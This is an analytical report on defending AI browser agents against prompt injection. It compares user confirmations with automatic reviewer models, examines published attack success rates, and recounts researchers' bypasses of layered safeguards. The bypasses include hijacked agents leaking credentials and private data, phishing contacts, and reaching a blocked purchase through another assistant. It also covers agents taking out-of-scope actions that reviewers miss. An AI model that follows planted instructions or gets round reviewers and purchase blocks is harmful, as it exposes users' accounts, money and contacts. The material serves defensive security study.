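Confirmations take much less of the user's time than watching. The hypothetical user from the watch-mode example has 1,000 five-minute tasks, one of which contains an attack, and would spend 83 hours watching them all. If the agent instead asks for one confirmation per task, and each takes ten seconds to read, the user spends 2.8 hours. If the user refuses half of the harmful requests, they spend an average of 5.6 hours for each attack stopped.

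The estimate is much worse under less generous assumptions. If the user refuses only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they spend about 20 hours answering questions for each attack they stop. If each question also takes a minute, counting the lost concentration, the figure rises to about 123 hours. Attacks that never trigger a question get through no matter how carefully the user reads.

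Confirmations can also delay a task much longer than they take to answer. An agent in a cloud browser may find the last table at a restaurant while the user is in a meeting, ask for permission to book it, and still be waiting when someone else takes it. The user can avoid this by approving the booking in advance, but only without seeing the final details.

Asking before every action is even more disruptive. If a task has 30 actions and each question takes five seconds, the user spends only two and a half minutes answering, but the questions are spread over the whole task, so the user can't do much else. OpenAI says its business products let employers set policies for their staff that require approval before consequential actions. For other users, vendors increasingly try to reduce the number of questions by letting a second model answer the routine ones.

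## Automatic review in place of the user's approval

A second model can check every action an agent proposes without interrupting the user, and boredom doesn't make its checks less careful. It may also catch a harmful step that a tired user would approve. However, an attacker may be able to manipulate the reviewing model too, and its only evidence of what the user wants is what the user has typed.

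The side panel of Claude in Chrome now starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", with manual approval as an option. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps.

### How Claude's reviewer works

Suppose Claude is comparing printers and opens the page with the planted review. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan the page's content for signs of injection. If they find any, they leave the text in place but warn Claude to treat it with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user.

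If Claude follows the planted instructions anyway and tries to open the mail site, a classifier compares that step with the user's original request before the browser carries it out. Comparing printers doesn't require opening an inbox, so the classifier should block the step. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the classifier keeps blocking its steps, Claude goes back to asking permission for every step, according to Anthropic's permissions guide.

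In a third mode, "Skip all approvals", neither the user nor the reviewer has to approve actions. Someone tired of approval questions might choose it without realising that "Automatically approve" would also avoid most of them. Anthropic recommends skipping all approvals only for people who completely trust everything involved in the task, which is rarely possible on the open web.

Anthropic says the browser extension uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the material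 the agent has read because it may contain planted instructions.

The browser reviewer has less of this protection because it "can see the latest screenshot", according to Anthropic's safety page. If the planted review is on the screen, the reviewer may read it too. The reviewer probably needs the screenshot because the location of a click means little without the page. Anthropic can also keep the screenshot in its record of the check, which is a privacy concern for anyone whose agent is working in their inbox.

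### Chrome's reviewer, which never sees the page

Google isolates the User Alignment Critic, Chrome's vetting model, more strictly. The critic receives a description of each action but never the page. If it vetoes an action, it sends the reason to the planning model, which can then try something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) confirms that the critic was still part of auto browse in August 2026.

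Isolation keeps a planted review from influencing the critic directly, but it also withholds legitimate information. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel the older of two printer orders and the page shows a "Cancel" button beside each, a description of the click may not reveal which order it would cancel. Parker concedes that the critic has less context but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. Google doesn't appear to have published what the description contains, or whether the browser or the planner writes it. If the planner writes it, a hijacked planner might be able to describe a harmful action as harmless.

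Without enough context, a reviewing model can approve many actions it should block. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to review coding agents' commands to cancel computing jobs. The commands often identified a job only by number. Even with an exact description of the kinds of jobs the user had authorised the agent to cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations they should have blocked. When they also had the earlier output describing each job, they approved only 4%. That output contained no planted instructions, so the result doesn't show how the models would perform under attack.

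### OpenAI's narrower checks

OpenAI's "Auto approve" setting for ChatGPT's cloud browser reviews only web addresses, so an agent might open the real mail site and read the messages there without asking the user for approval.

OpenAI has built a fuller reviewer for Codex, its programming agent, which works in a sandbox. *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may take steps outside the sandbox, such as opening a new website. The reviewer can read what Codex has read and occasionally look up missing facts. It doesn't review actions that are already allowed, so later clicks on an approved site may get no review.

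| Reviewer | What it reviews | What it sees | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, "Automatically approve" | Each action | The request, the action and the latest screenshot | Claude tries a safer way or asks the user |
| User Alignment Critic in Chrome | Each action | The user's goal and a description of the action | The planner tries again or returns control |
| "Auto approve" in ChatGPT's cloud browser | Each new web address | The address | ChatGPT asks the user |
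| Auto-review in Codex | Steps outside the sandbox, including new sites | The conversation, the action and what the agent has read | Codex tries a safer way or asks the user |

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a harmful action, or raise a false alarm by blocking an action the user would have wanted. Making the reviewer stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Anthropic tested Claude Code's reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted this because false alarms add up over a task. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would interrupt 93% of harmless 30-action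 browser tasks, while a rate of 0.4% would interrupt 11%.

With only 52 harmful cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A browser reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out my printer order" as permission to cancel the order.

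OpenAI's results look similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 Codex actions needed approval. The reviewer refused seven of the 720. Codex found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720. On test cases OpenAI invented, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection.

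Independent researchers got much worse results when they gave agents vague instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used 128 tasks, such as clearing out old files, that didn't fully specify what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it checked. The overall miss rate was higher, at 81%, because Claude Code lets the agent edit files within a project without review. Anthropic says its browser reviewer checks every action, so this gap may not exist in Chrome.

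Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks in newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and in Qwen Code, a competing agent. All three automatic reviewers missed most of the out-of-scope actions. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named person and project. Misses and false alarms both fell sharply.

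| Test | Reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | Claude Code | 5.7% | Not measured separately |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases of going too far | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that staff had approved |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 70.3% of those reviewed | 31.9% |
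| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | Codex | 20% to 26% | 3% |

Most of the failures in the last group of tests came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known those rules, although a cautious one could have asked. A stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one.

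### How far the coding results apply to browsers

No vendor appears to have published separate miss and false-alarm rates for a browser agent's automatic reviewer. Anthropic's attack tests measure its browser defences together and don't count the harmless actions those defences block.

The percentages from programming probably don't apply to browsing. A reviewer can usually tell what a command will do by reading it, but the effect of a click depends on the page. The browser reviewer also sees a screenshot that may contain an attacker's text, and Claude Code's reviewer was designed to avoid seeing such text. Some browser decisions should be easier, though. A programmer's agent often has good reason to run unfamiliar software or delete files, but an agent comparing printers has almost no reason to open an inbox.

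A harmful action that the automatic reviewer misses may also do more damage in a browser than in a coding tool, because programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a user can't take back a message sent to a stranger.

The problem with consent is more likely to carry over, because people are just as vague when they ask for help with email or shopping. A user who asks an agent to tidy their inbox may not say which messages they want to keep, and a reviewer that reads only the request has no way to identify them.

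### A tired person and a model that attackers can deceive

In the study where Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewing model's rate stayed flat. The testers refused only six commands that the model would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

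This is strong evidence for automatic review of obvious dangers. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lacked a user's main advantage, which is knowing what they wanted. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an action was often wrong only because of whose files it affected. The files' owner might have noticed that if the approval request named the files clearly. No study appears to have compared people and models on both obvious dangers and those that depend on what the user wanted.

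Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, possibly for different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* found that users were often unaware of lapses in their oversight. A reviewing model's mistakes are also easy to miss, because when the model approves a harmful action, the user is not asked about it.

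An attacker can test attacks on a reviewing model beforehand more easily than on a particular user. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 Johann Rehberger got past Claude Code's reviewer in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, and that the response he received described isolation and network limits as the real protection.

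A company can improve a reviewing model for all its users at once, though. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's reviewer and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the files and systems it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

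Willison, who prefers automatic review to constant approval requests, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also doesn't see how a reviewer could stop a step that looks like a normal part of the task but starts an attacker's software.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still recommends switching to manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar sites and steps that are hard to undo. That makes sense for someone who has few such tasks and reads every request. But switching may turn off the model's check for the riskiest steps. Anthropic's browser safety page says in one place that a classifier checks every action, and in another that automatic screening runs in "Automatically approve", so it is unclear whether the check also runs under manual approval. Requiring approval from both the model and the user would be safer for risky steps.

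### Asking only about the uncertain cases

A product could let the model approve routine steps, block plainly harmful ones, and ask the user only when the answer depends on what they want. This would take much less of the user's time than one confirmation per task. If the hypothetical user's 1,000 tasks had 30 actions each, the model would wrongly flag about 120 actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Answering 120 questions at ten seconds each would take 20 minutes, compared with 2.8 hours for confirming every task.

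Letting the user overrule the reviewer can remove much of the protection it provides. If the reviewer flags 83% of harmful actions and the user refuses half of those, about 42% are stopped. If the user refuses only 13.6%, 11% are stopped. Blocking every flagged action would stop the full 83%. It would also block 120 harmless actions, though the agent could work around many of those blocks.

Developers therefore have to choose carefully which questions reach the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending secrets to an outsider, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or do it themselves. OpenAI lets a Codex user approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

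The best cases to refer to the user are those in which the reviewer detects a danger but can't tell whether the user agreed to it. Codex's reviewer already rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because the harm seemed limited or reversible. If Codex had required the user's approval whenever the authorisation rating was low, the user would have had a chance to stop all 16.

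Asking the user before the task starts may be even better. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and ordinary users would forget some of them. Users seem to engage more with plans than with individual permissions. In Claude Code they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The newer side panel in Chrome may ask a question or two before Claude starts, but it no longer shows a plan.

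If an attacker deceives the reviewer, the reviewer may not flag any uncertainty, so none of these designs would alert the user to the attack. Handing control back to the user has risks even when the reviewer works correctly. If a hijacked agent is blocked repeatedly, Claude in Chrome starts asking the user to approve each step, and a tired user may allow what the model refused. Codex instead interrupts its work after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. This is safer when nobody is watching, because the harmful step stays undone until the user returns.

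## What the published attack success rates measure

In Anthropic's latest browser tests, almost no attacks succeed against a new Claude model when automatic review and the detectors are both running. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this "a big deal", and Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), described the model as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Willison had objected that the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate was far too high. That objection doesn't apply to the new result, but it's still unclear whether a low rate in a developer's own test means the product is safe.

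A success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the agent. Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards let through 1.4% of attacks in one of the company's tests and 16.7% in another.

### Anthropic's results since the pilot

For the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Claude worked in autonomous mode, without asking for most approvals. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as text hidden in form fields, new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic didn't say how many cases that set contained. Five successes in 14 attempts would be enough to produce 35.7%, so the zero may come from very few attempts.

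In November 2025 Anthropic reported tests of Opus 4.5 against an attack program that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The program succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

By August 2026, Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in its original test even without detectors or automatic review, so Anthropic retired the test. It had also changed how it judged whether an attack had worked, and said the new method mistook fewer failed attacks for successes. Part of the improvement on the old test may come from this change in judging.

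The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional security testers, which succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5 without added safeguards. These figures exclude attacks that never reached the model because the agent took a route on which it didn't open the planted text. Excluding them is stricter, because the agent gets no credit for missing an attack by chance. If half the attacks had missed Opus 4.5, for example, only 8.8% of all attacks would have succeeded.

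With current detectors and automatic review, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

| Published | Test | Model | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific attack types | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
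| July 2026 | 129 environments, ten attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Same | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Same | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Professional attacks that reached the model | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with November 2025 detectors |
| August 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Safeguards that did well on one test have twice done badly on a later one. The pilot's safeguards halved the attack success rate in August 2025 but cut it by only a twentieth for Opus 4.5 in November. The November safeguards cut it by more than four fifths at the time but by only a twentieth on the 2026 test. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed. But developers fix the attacks they know about, so the current success rates of zero probably won't all hold against the next set of professional attacks.

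The July figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and show that a more capable model isn't always harder to hijack. Without safeguards, nearly 400 attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, about 30 times as many as against Sonnet 5. With safeguards, none succeeded against either model. Mythos 5's drop from nearly 400 to zero is the best evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results about as good as Opus 5's or better on every injection test it includes.

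### What a zero result rules out

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that make this chance less than 5%. The cutoff is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Even if the attacks in all 123 cases of Anthropic's first test had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.4% by this standard.

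In the July test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments when the safeguards were on. If each environment counts as one trial, the upper limit on the success rate is about 2.3%. Each environment had ten attempts, so the limit would fall to 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent.

The results without safeguards show that the attempts weren't independent. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, or about 48. If those successes had been independent, about 40 environments would have had at least one, but only 11 of the 129 did, and in those 11 the attacks worked about 43% of the time. Repeating an attack in the same environment evidently adds little information, so the realistic limit is much nearer 2.3% than 0.23%.

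Anthropic tells users that its safeguards reduce the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 to less than 0.08%. That matches the July result for the same model of one success in 1,290 attempts. But those attempts covered 129 environments, one of which was breached, so the true rate per environment could be as high as about 3.6%.

These limits account only for chance variation in which attacks were included in the test. They would apply to another batch of attacks from the same testers, but the test provides no upper limit for attacks by a criminal with a new technique.

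### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and revises the attack until it works. A fixed list of attacks can't reproduce this, and Anthropic warns that such lists can give "a false sense of security". In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

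Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

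Claude has since become much more resistant to persistent attackers. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. With 200 attempts, attacks broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used in a similar test in July. In the July test, 200 attempts at each scenario broke only one of the 14 for Opus 5, with or without detectors. Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, but the change over five months is still large.

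Anthropic's browser test seems to be a weaker test of the safeguards. Anthropic calls the test adaptive in its July card, but explains in its card for Fable 5.1 that testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. If the July test worked the same way, nobody revised an attack after seeing automatic review block it. The zero success rate would then show that attacks built for an older model fail against the new safeguards, but not how long a skilled tester would need to get past them. Johann Rehberger worked directly against Claude Code's reviewer in August and succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

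Anthropic notes that its tests also favour the attacker in some ways. In the coding and graphical tests, the attacker practises on the same scenarios that Anthropic then uses for scoring. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what the victim's agent is doing, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. But an attacker can practise on their own subscription, and a common request such as "draft replies to my email" isn't hard to guess.

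### Figures for OpenAI, Google and Perplexity

OpenAI tested Operator in January 2025 on 31 scenarios with attacks that had worked on earlier versions of its model. It reported that the attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios without any protection, 47% with only written instructions, and 23% after further training. Four months later, it reported 20% for the version based on o3, which is about one scenario fewer than the 23%.

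Operator's separate screen monitor caught 99% of the attacks in its own test, up from 79% before an update. OpenAI made the update within a day of a session in which testers found new attacks. The fix was quick, but the earlier figure shows that the monitor could miss many attacks that nobody had yet thought to write.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a success rate for attacks on Atlas or ChatGPT's cloud browser with all their safeguards running. The closest recent comparison is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. It uses attacks from public competitions that worked on several models. In July, Anthropic reported that a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against its own Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 20.0% and 2.0%.

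Gray Swan then added newer attacks and scenarios. On the updated benchmark, Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double its earlier rate. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%, and the strongest model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, according to Anthropic.

The benchmark compares models, not browser products, across coding, software tools and graphical interfaces. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection detectors and the rival models through their public services, which may have had some protection. Anthropic left models whose weaknesses the competitions had already exposed out of its latest comparison, to be fair to them. The results don't show whether ChatGPT's cloud browser is easier to hijack than Claude in Chrome.

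The model a user selects may not be the one that reads the planted text. When Anthropic's cybersecurity filters flag a request, Anthropic sometimes passes it to the older Opus 4.8. In a coding test with this rule active, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the answered requests sent to Opus 5. Attacks succeeded 2.68% of the time in that test, compared with 0.56% in July. These switches were much rarer in the graphical tests on Gray Swan's benchmark, so browser users are probably less affected than programmers.

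Google measures attack success whenever it changes Chrome's agent but doesn't appear to have published the results. In late 2025, Perplexity released a detector called BrowseSafe and a public set of test pages. The pages measure how well a detector recognises planted text, not how often attacks on Comet succeed. Outsiders have to rely on experiments such as the one by Wang and colleagues, which used a few imitation sites and one basic plan of attack. It showed that Comet was vulnerable but didn't give a success rate for attacks in general.

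### From a percentage to a number of victims

The number of successful hijacks also depends on how many attacks agents encounter. Suppose a million people each give their agent 20 tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 contains a serious attack. The agents then encounter 2,000 attacks a month. The one-in-10,000 rate is a guess, and if attacks were ten times as common, every result below would be ten times as large.

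| Assumed success rate | Where the rate comes from | Expected hijacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | Opus 4.5 with November 2025 detectors, on the 2026 test | 334 |
| 2.3% | Upper limit for no successes in 129 environments | 46 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.5 with the same safeguards, on the November 2025 test | 28 |
| 0.3% | Fable 5 with all safeguards | 6 |
| 0.08% | Opus 4.8 with all safeguards | 1.6 |

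Six hijacks a month among a million users would be a good record for almost any security product. Most people would also accept 46 hijacks a month if they usually led to an unwanted survey, but not if they usually emptied the user's bank account.

These averages apply to real use only if the attacks people meet are as varied as the ones in the tests. A real attacker would send the best one to everybody. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the average success rate was 3.70%, but it was about 43% in the 11 environments where any attack succeeded. An attacker who used an attack with a 43% success rate on 50,000 unprotected agents could expect about 21,500 hijacks, compared with 1,850 at the average rate. Safeguards make such an attack harder for attackers to find.

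### Severity, users and individual safeguards

An attack success rate counts a hijacked agent that fills in a survey the same as one that deletes an inbox. OpenAI manually reviewed the scenarios that Operator still failed and found only one truly concerning, which the screen monitor caught. The 23% rate therefore overstated the danger. Anthropic reviewed the attacks that still succeeded in its August 2026 test and described them all as low-severity.

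This is more reassuring if the test included many severe attacks, but Anthropic didn't say how many there were. If Fable 5's 0.3% attack success rate came from about 1,300 attempts, roughly four attacks succeeded. If half the attacks were severe and severity didn't affect whether they worked, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four successes were mild, or a 1 in 2 chance if they came from a single scenario.

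The rates also don't account for the user's decisions. Anthropic ran all its pilot tests in autonomous mode, so no user could refuse a strange request. An attentive user would have stopped some of the successful attacks, but a user can also approve a step that automatic review had blocked. A test that ends at the block would count that attack as a failure.

Published results are even less informative about individual product safeguards. The attack success rate in Anthropic's pilot fell from 23.6% to 11.2% after several changes, including revised instructions, blocked categories of sites and early detectors, but Anthropic didn't report how much each contributed. OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on ordinary tasks, its monitor on collected attacks and its model on another set, so the scores can't be combined into a rate for the whole product. No vendor appears to have published a test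 of the same attacks with and without logged-out mode, a site restriction or watch mode.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Logged-out mode, site restrictions, watch mode and confirmations can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Researchers could run every attack under all 16, with real people for the safeguards that depend on them. They would have to measure harm as well as whether the agent obeyed the attacker. Logged-out mode would look worthless if they counted a hijacked agent's visit to the mail site as a success for the attacker, but close to perfect if they counted only emails that leave the mailbox. Anthropic already uses code inside its browser environments to check whether an injection succeeded, so it could probably measure harm without building a new test.

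## What published bypasses show about the layers together

No one has yet tested the safeguards in combination, so the best evidence on how they work together comes from researchers who bypassed several at once. Since February 2025, researchers have done this with Operator, Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome.

Critics take these bypasses as a sign that one good deception can defeat all the layers together. Defenders can answer that some layers held, that others took the researchers days of work to bypass, and that vendors have since changed or closed much of what the researchers tested.

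### How much a second layer adds

When two safeguards each miss one attack in ten, their combined miss rate is one in a hundred if they fail independently, and up to one in ten if the same deception defeats both. Most real pairs probably fall in between. For example, if the second misses half of the attacks that get past the first, the combined rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or one in twenty.

In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, human testers and a reviewing model evidently tended to miss the same dangers. The model missed about 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. By a rough estimate, they would have stopped about 16 if they had refused them at their overall rate of 13.6%. The overlap occurred even though the commands were plainly harmful and not attacks designed to fool both the model and a person.

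The layers in a browser agent may overlap because so many of them are AI models. OpenAI said of Operator's defences at launch that "many rely on machine learning models" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Several layers also have to judge whether the user wanted a given step, so an attacker who can make a harmful step look like part of the task may get past a site check, a confirmation and an automatic review with the same deception.

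### Losses that came before any question

Operator had three safeguards running when Johann Rehberger attacked it in February 2025. It asked the user to watch certain pages, it asked for confirmation in the chat, and a separate monitor could pause the task. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how he still got it to leak private details from the user's signed-in accounts, including an email address, home address and phone number.

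The confirmations worked much better against direct changes to an account. When Rehberger tried to make Operator press an "update" button, it generally asked for confirmation, although his first attempt changed a public status without a prompt. He got the private details out by avoiding the steps that usually triggered a confirmation request. Both the monitor and the confirmations tended to step in just before an obviously risky action. The leak didn't contain one, so it could get past both even if they had no other weakness in common.

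The monitor caught some of Rehberger's attempts. OpenAI had said it could add suspicious patterns to the monitor within hours, but when he tried again a few days later with a refined attack, he often succeeded.

LayerX found a similar gap in six products: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. One misleading page got all six to copy login credentials from a signed-in work account and pass them to the attacker. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that none of them flagged this as a breach of its rules. The test was controlled, and the credentials were a harmless text file. The attack also requires the user to ask the agent to work on the attacker's page, as the user did in the test.

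The main defence in LayerX's test was the models' own training to refuse harmful requests. LayerX recommends that agents also ask the user before reading data in a signed-in account. That would probably have stopped this attack, since the task had nothing to do with the user's work account. It would help much less with an agent that drafts email replies, because the agent would read private data all day and the user would soon approve every request.

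### Confirmations that appeared only sometimes

Comet's confirmations were unreliable in August 2025, when the security firm Guardio had it shop at a fake store. Comet occasionally stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout by hand. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in several other runs, Comet filled in the user's saved address and card details without asking.

Guardio's fake store worked without planted instructions, because the user asked for a watch and the agent failed to notice that the shop was a fraud. A detector that looks for commands hidden in a page would have found nothing, so the defence depended entirely on Comet recognising the payment as a reason to stop. Unreliable confirmations are particularly weak against large-scale fraud, because a criminal running a fake shop can profit from whichever customers aren't asked.

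The same month, Brave showed that a stranger's comment could make Comet hand over a one-time login code from the user's email. Websites send these codes to protect an account even after a thief has the password. This second layer failed along with the browser's defences because the agent could read the inbox where the code arrived.

In August 2026, Zenity presented far more damaging attacks on Claude in Chrome. Using one malicious email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox, its researchers obtained the test user's mail, shared the user's entire Google Drive and took over accounts at Slack, X and Claude. Two of the takeovers relied on codes or reset messages that arrived in the mailbox. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

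*Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks*, a summary of Zenity's research on the extension by the Thai cyber agency ThaiCERT, calls the asking mode largely "policy-based" and warns that Claude might still go beyond what the user meant to approve. Even in the strictest mode, the requirement that the model ask first is evidently not a hard limit.

### Five safeguards in Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, which describes an attack on Atlas, gives the most detailed account of layers working together. It calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the team had tested. Two detectors examined page content, a third check covered visits to sensitive sites, the agent's instructions required confirmation before it sent a message, and code stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button.

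The first four all failed. The researchers used a comment planted under a social media post to get Atlas to send phishing messages to every WhatsApp contact in the account they were using. In a second demonstration, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It would not press the buy button, and the researchers gave up trying to make it after a couple of days. Instead, they had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order, and the assistant complied.

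These results don't support the critics' simplest argument, that one deception defeats every layer. A crude page that had worked on Comet failed on Atlas because a detector recognised it, and the researchers then had to find a separate blind spot in each detector. Only the sensitive-site check and the confirmation were bypassed in the same way, by making Atlas treat the harmful step as something the user wanted.

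However, safeguards with separate weaknesses protect less than multiplying their failure rates suggests if an attacker can work on them one at a time. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries. Similarly, if four independent safeguards each let one attempt in ten through, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which safeguard stopped the attack and reuse whatever already works needs about 40.

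The researchers could see much of how Atlas's safeguards responded. Atlas called one page malicious and refused to continue, showed a red indicator when it stopped at a sensitive site, and asked a question before sending. In a later Guardio test, researchers used Comet's reasoning about its own actions to lead it into a phishing scam in under four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*. A vendor could make probing harder by hiding why the agent stopped, but honest users need that information to decide what to do next. Vendors could instead look for accounts that set off one safeguard after another, which would burden ordinary users less.

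OpenAI wanted watch mode to keep a person at the screen, and someone watching might also have limited the damage. Atlas kept its red indicator on while it messaged the contacts, so an attentive user could have stopped it after the first few messages. The friends who received those messages would still have been sent a phishing attempt from someone they trust.

### Blocks that left another route

The purchase block in Atlas worked, but the attacker's order still went through because the block covered a button rather than the purchase itself. Other limits enforced in code have also had gaps.

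Zenity's March 2026 attack on Comet started with a calendar invitation and reached the user's local files and password vault, as SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reported. Perplexity then added code to block the agent's access to local files, but Zenity bypassed the block twice. Zenity also bypassed measures in Chrome and Edge meant to keep agents away from pages served by programs on the user's own computer. On a test machine with developer tools installed, this let Zenity take control of the whole computer through Gemini and corrupt a database through Edge.

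Gaps like these are still easier to fix than a model's judgement, but if a vendor closes one reported route at a time, the next researcher will have a fairly good idea of where to look. Perplexity might have done better to stop the agent from opening files at all, if any customers could have managed without that feature.

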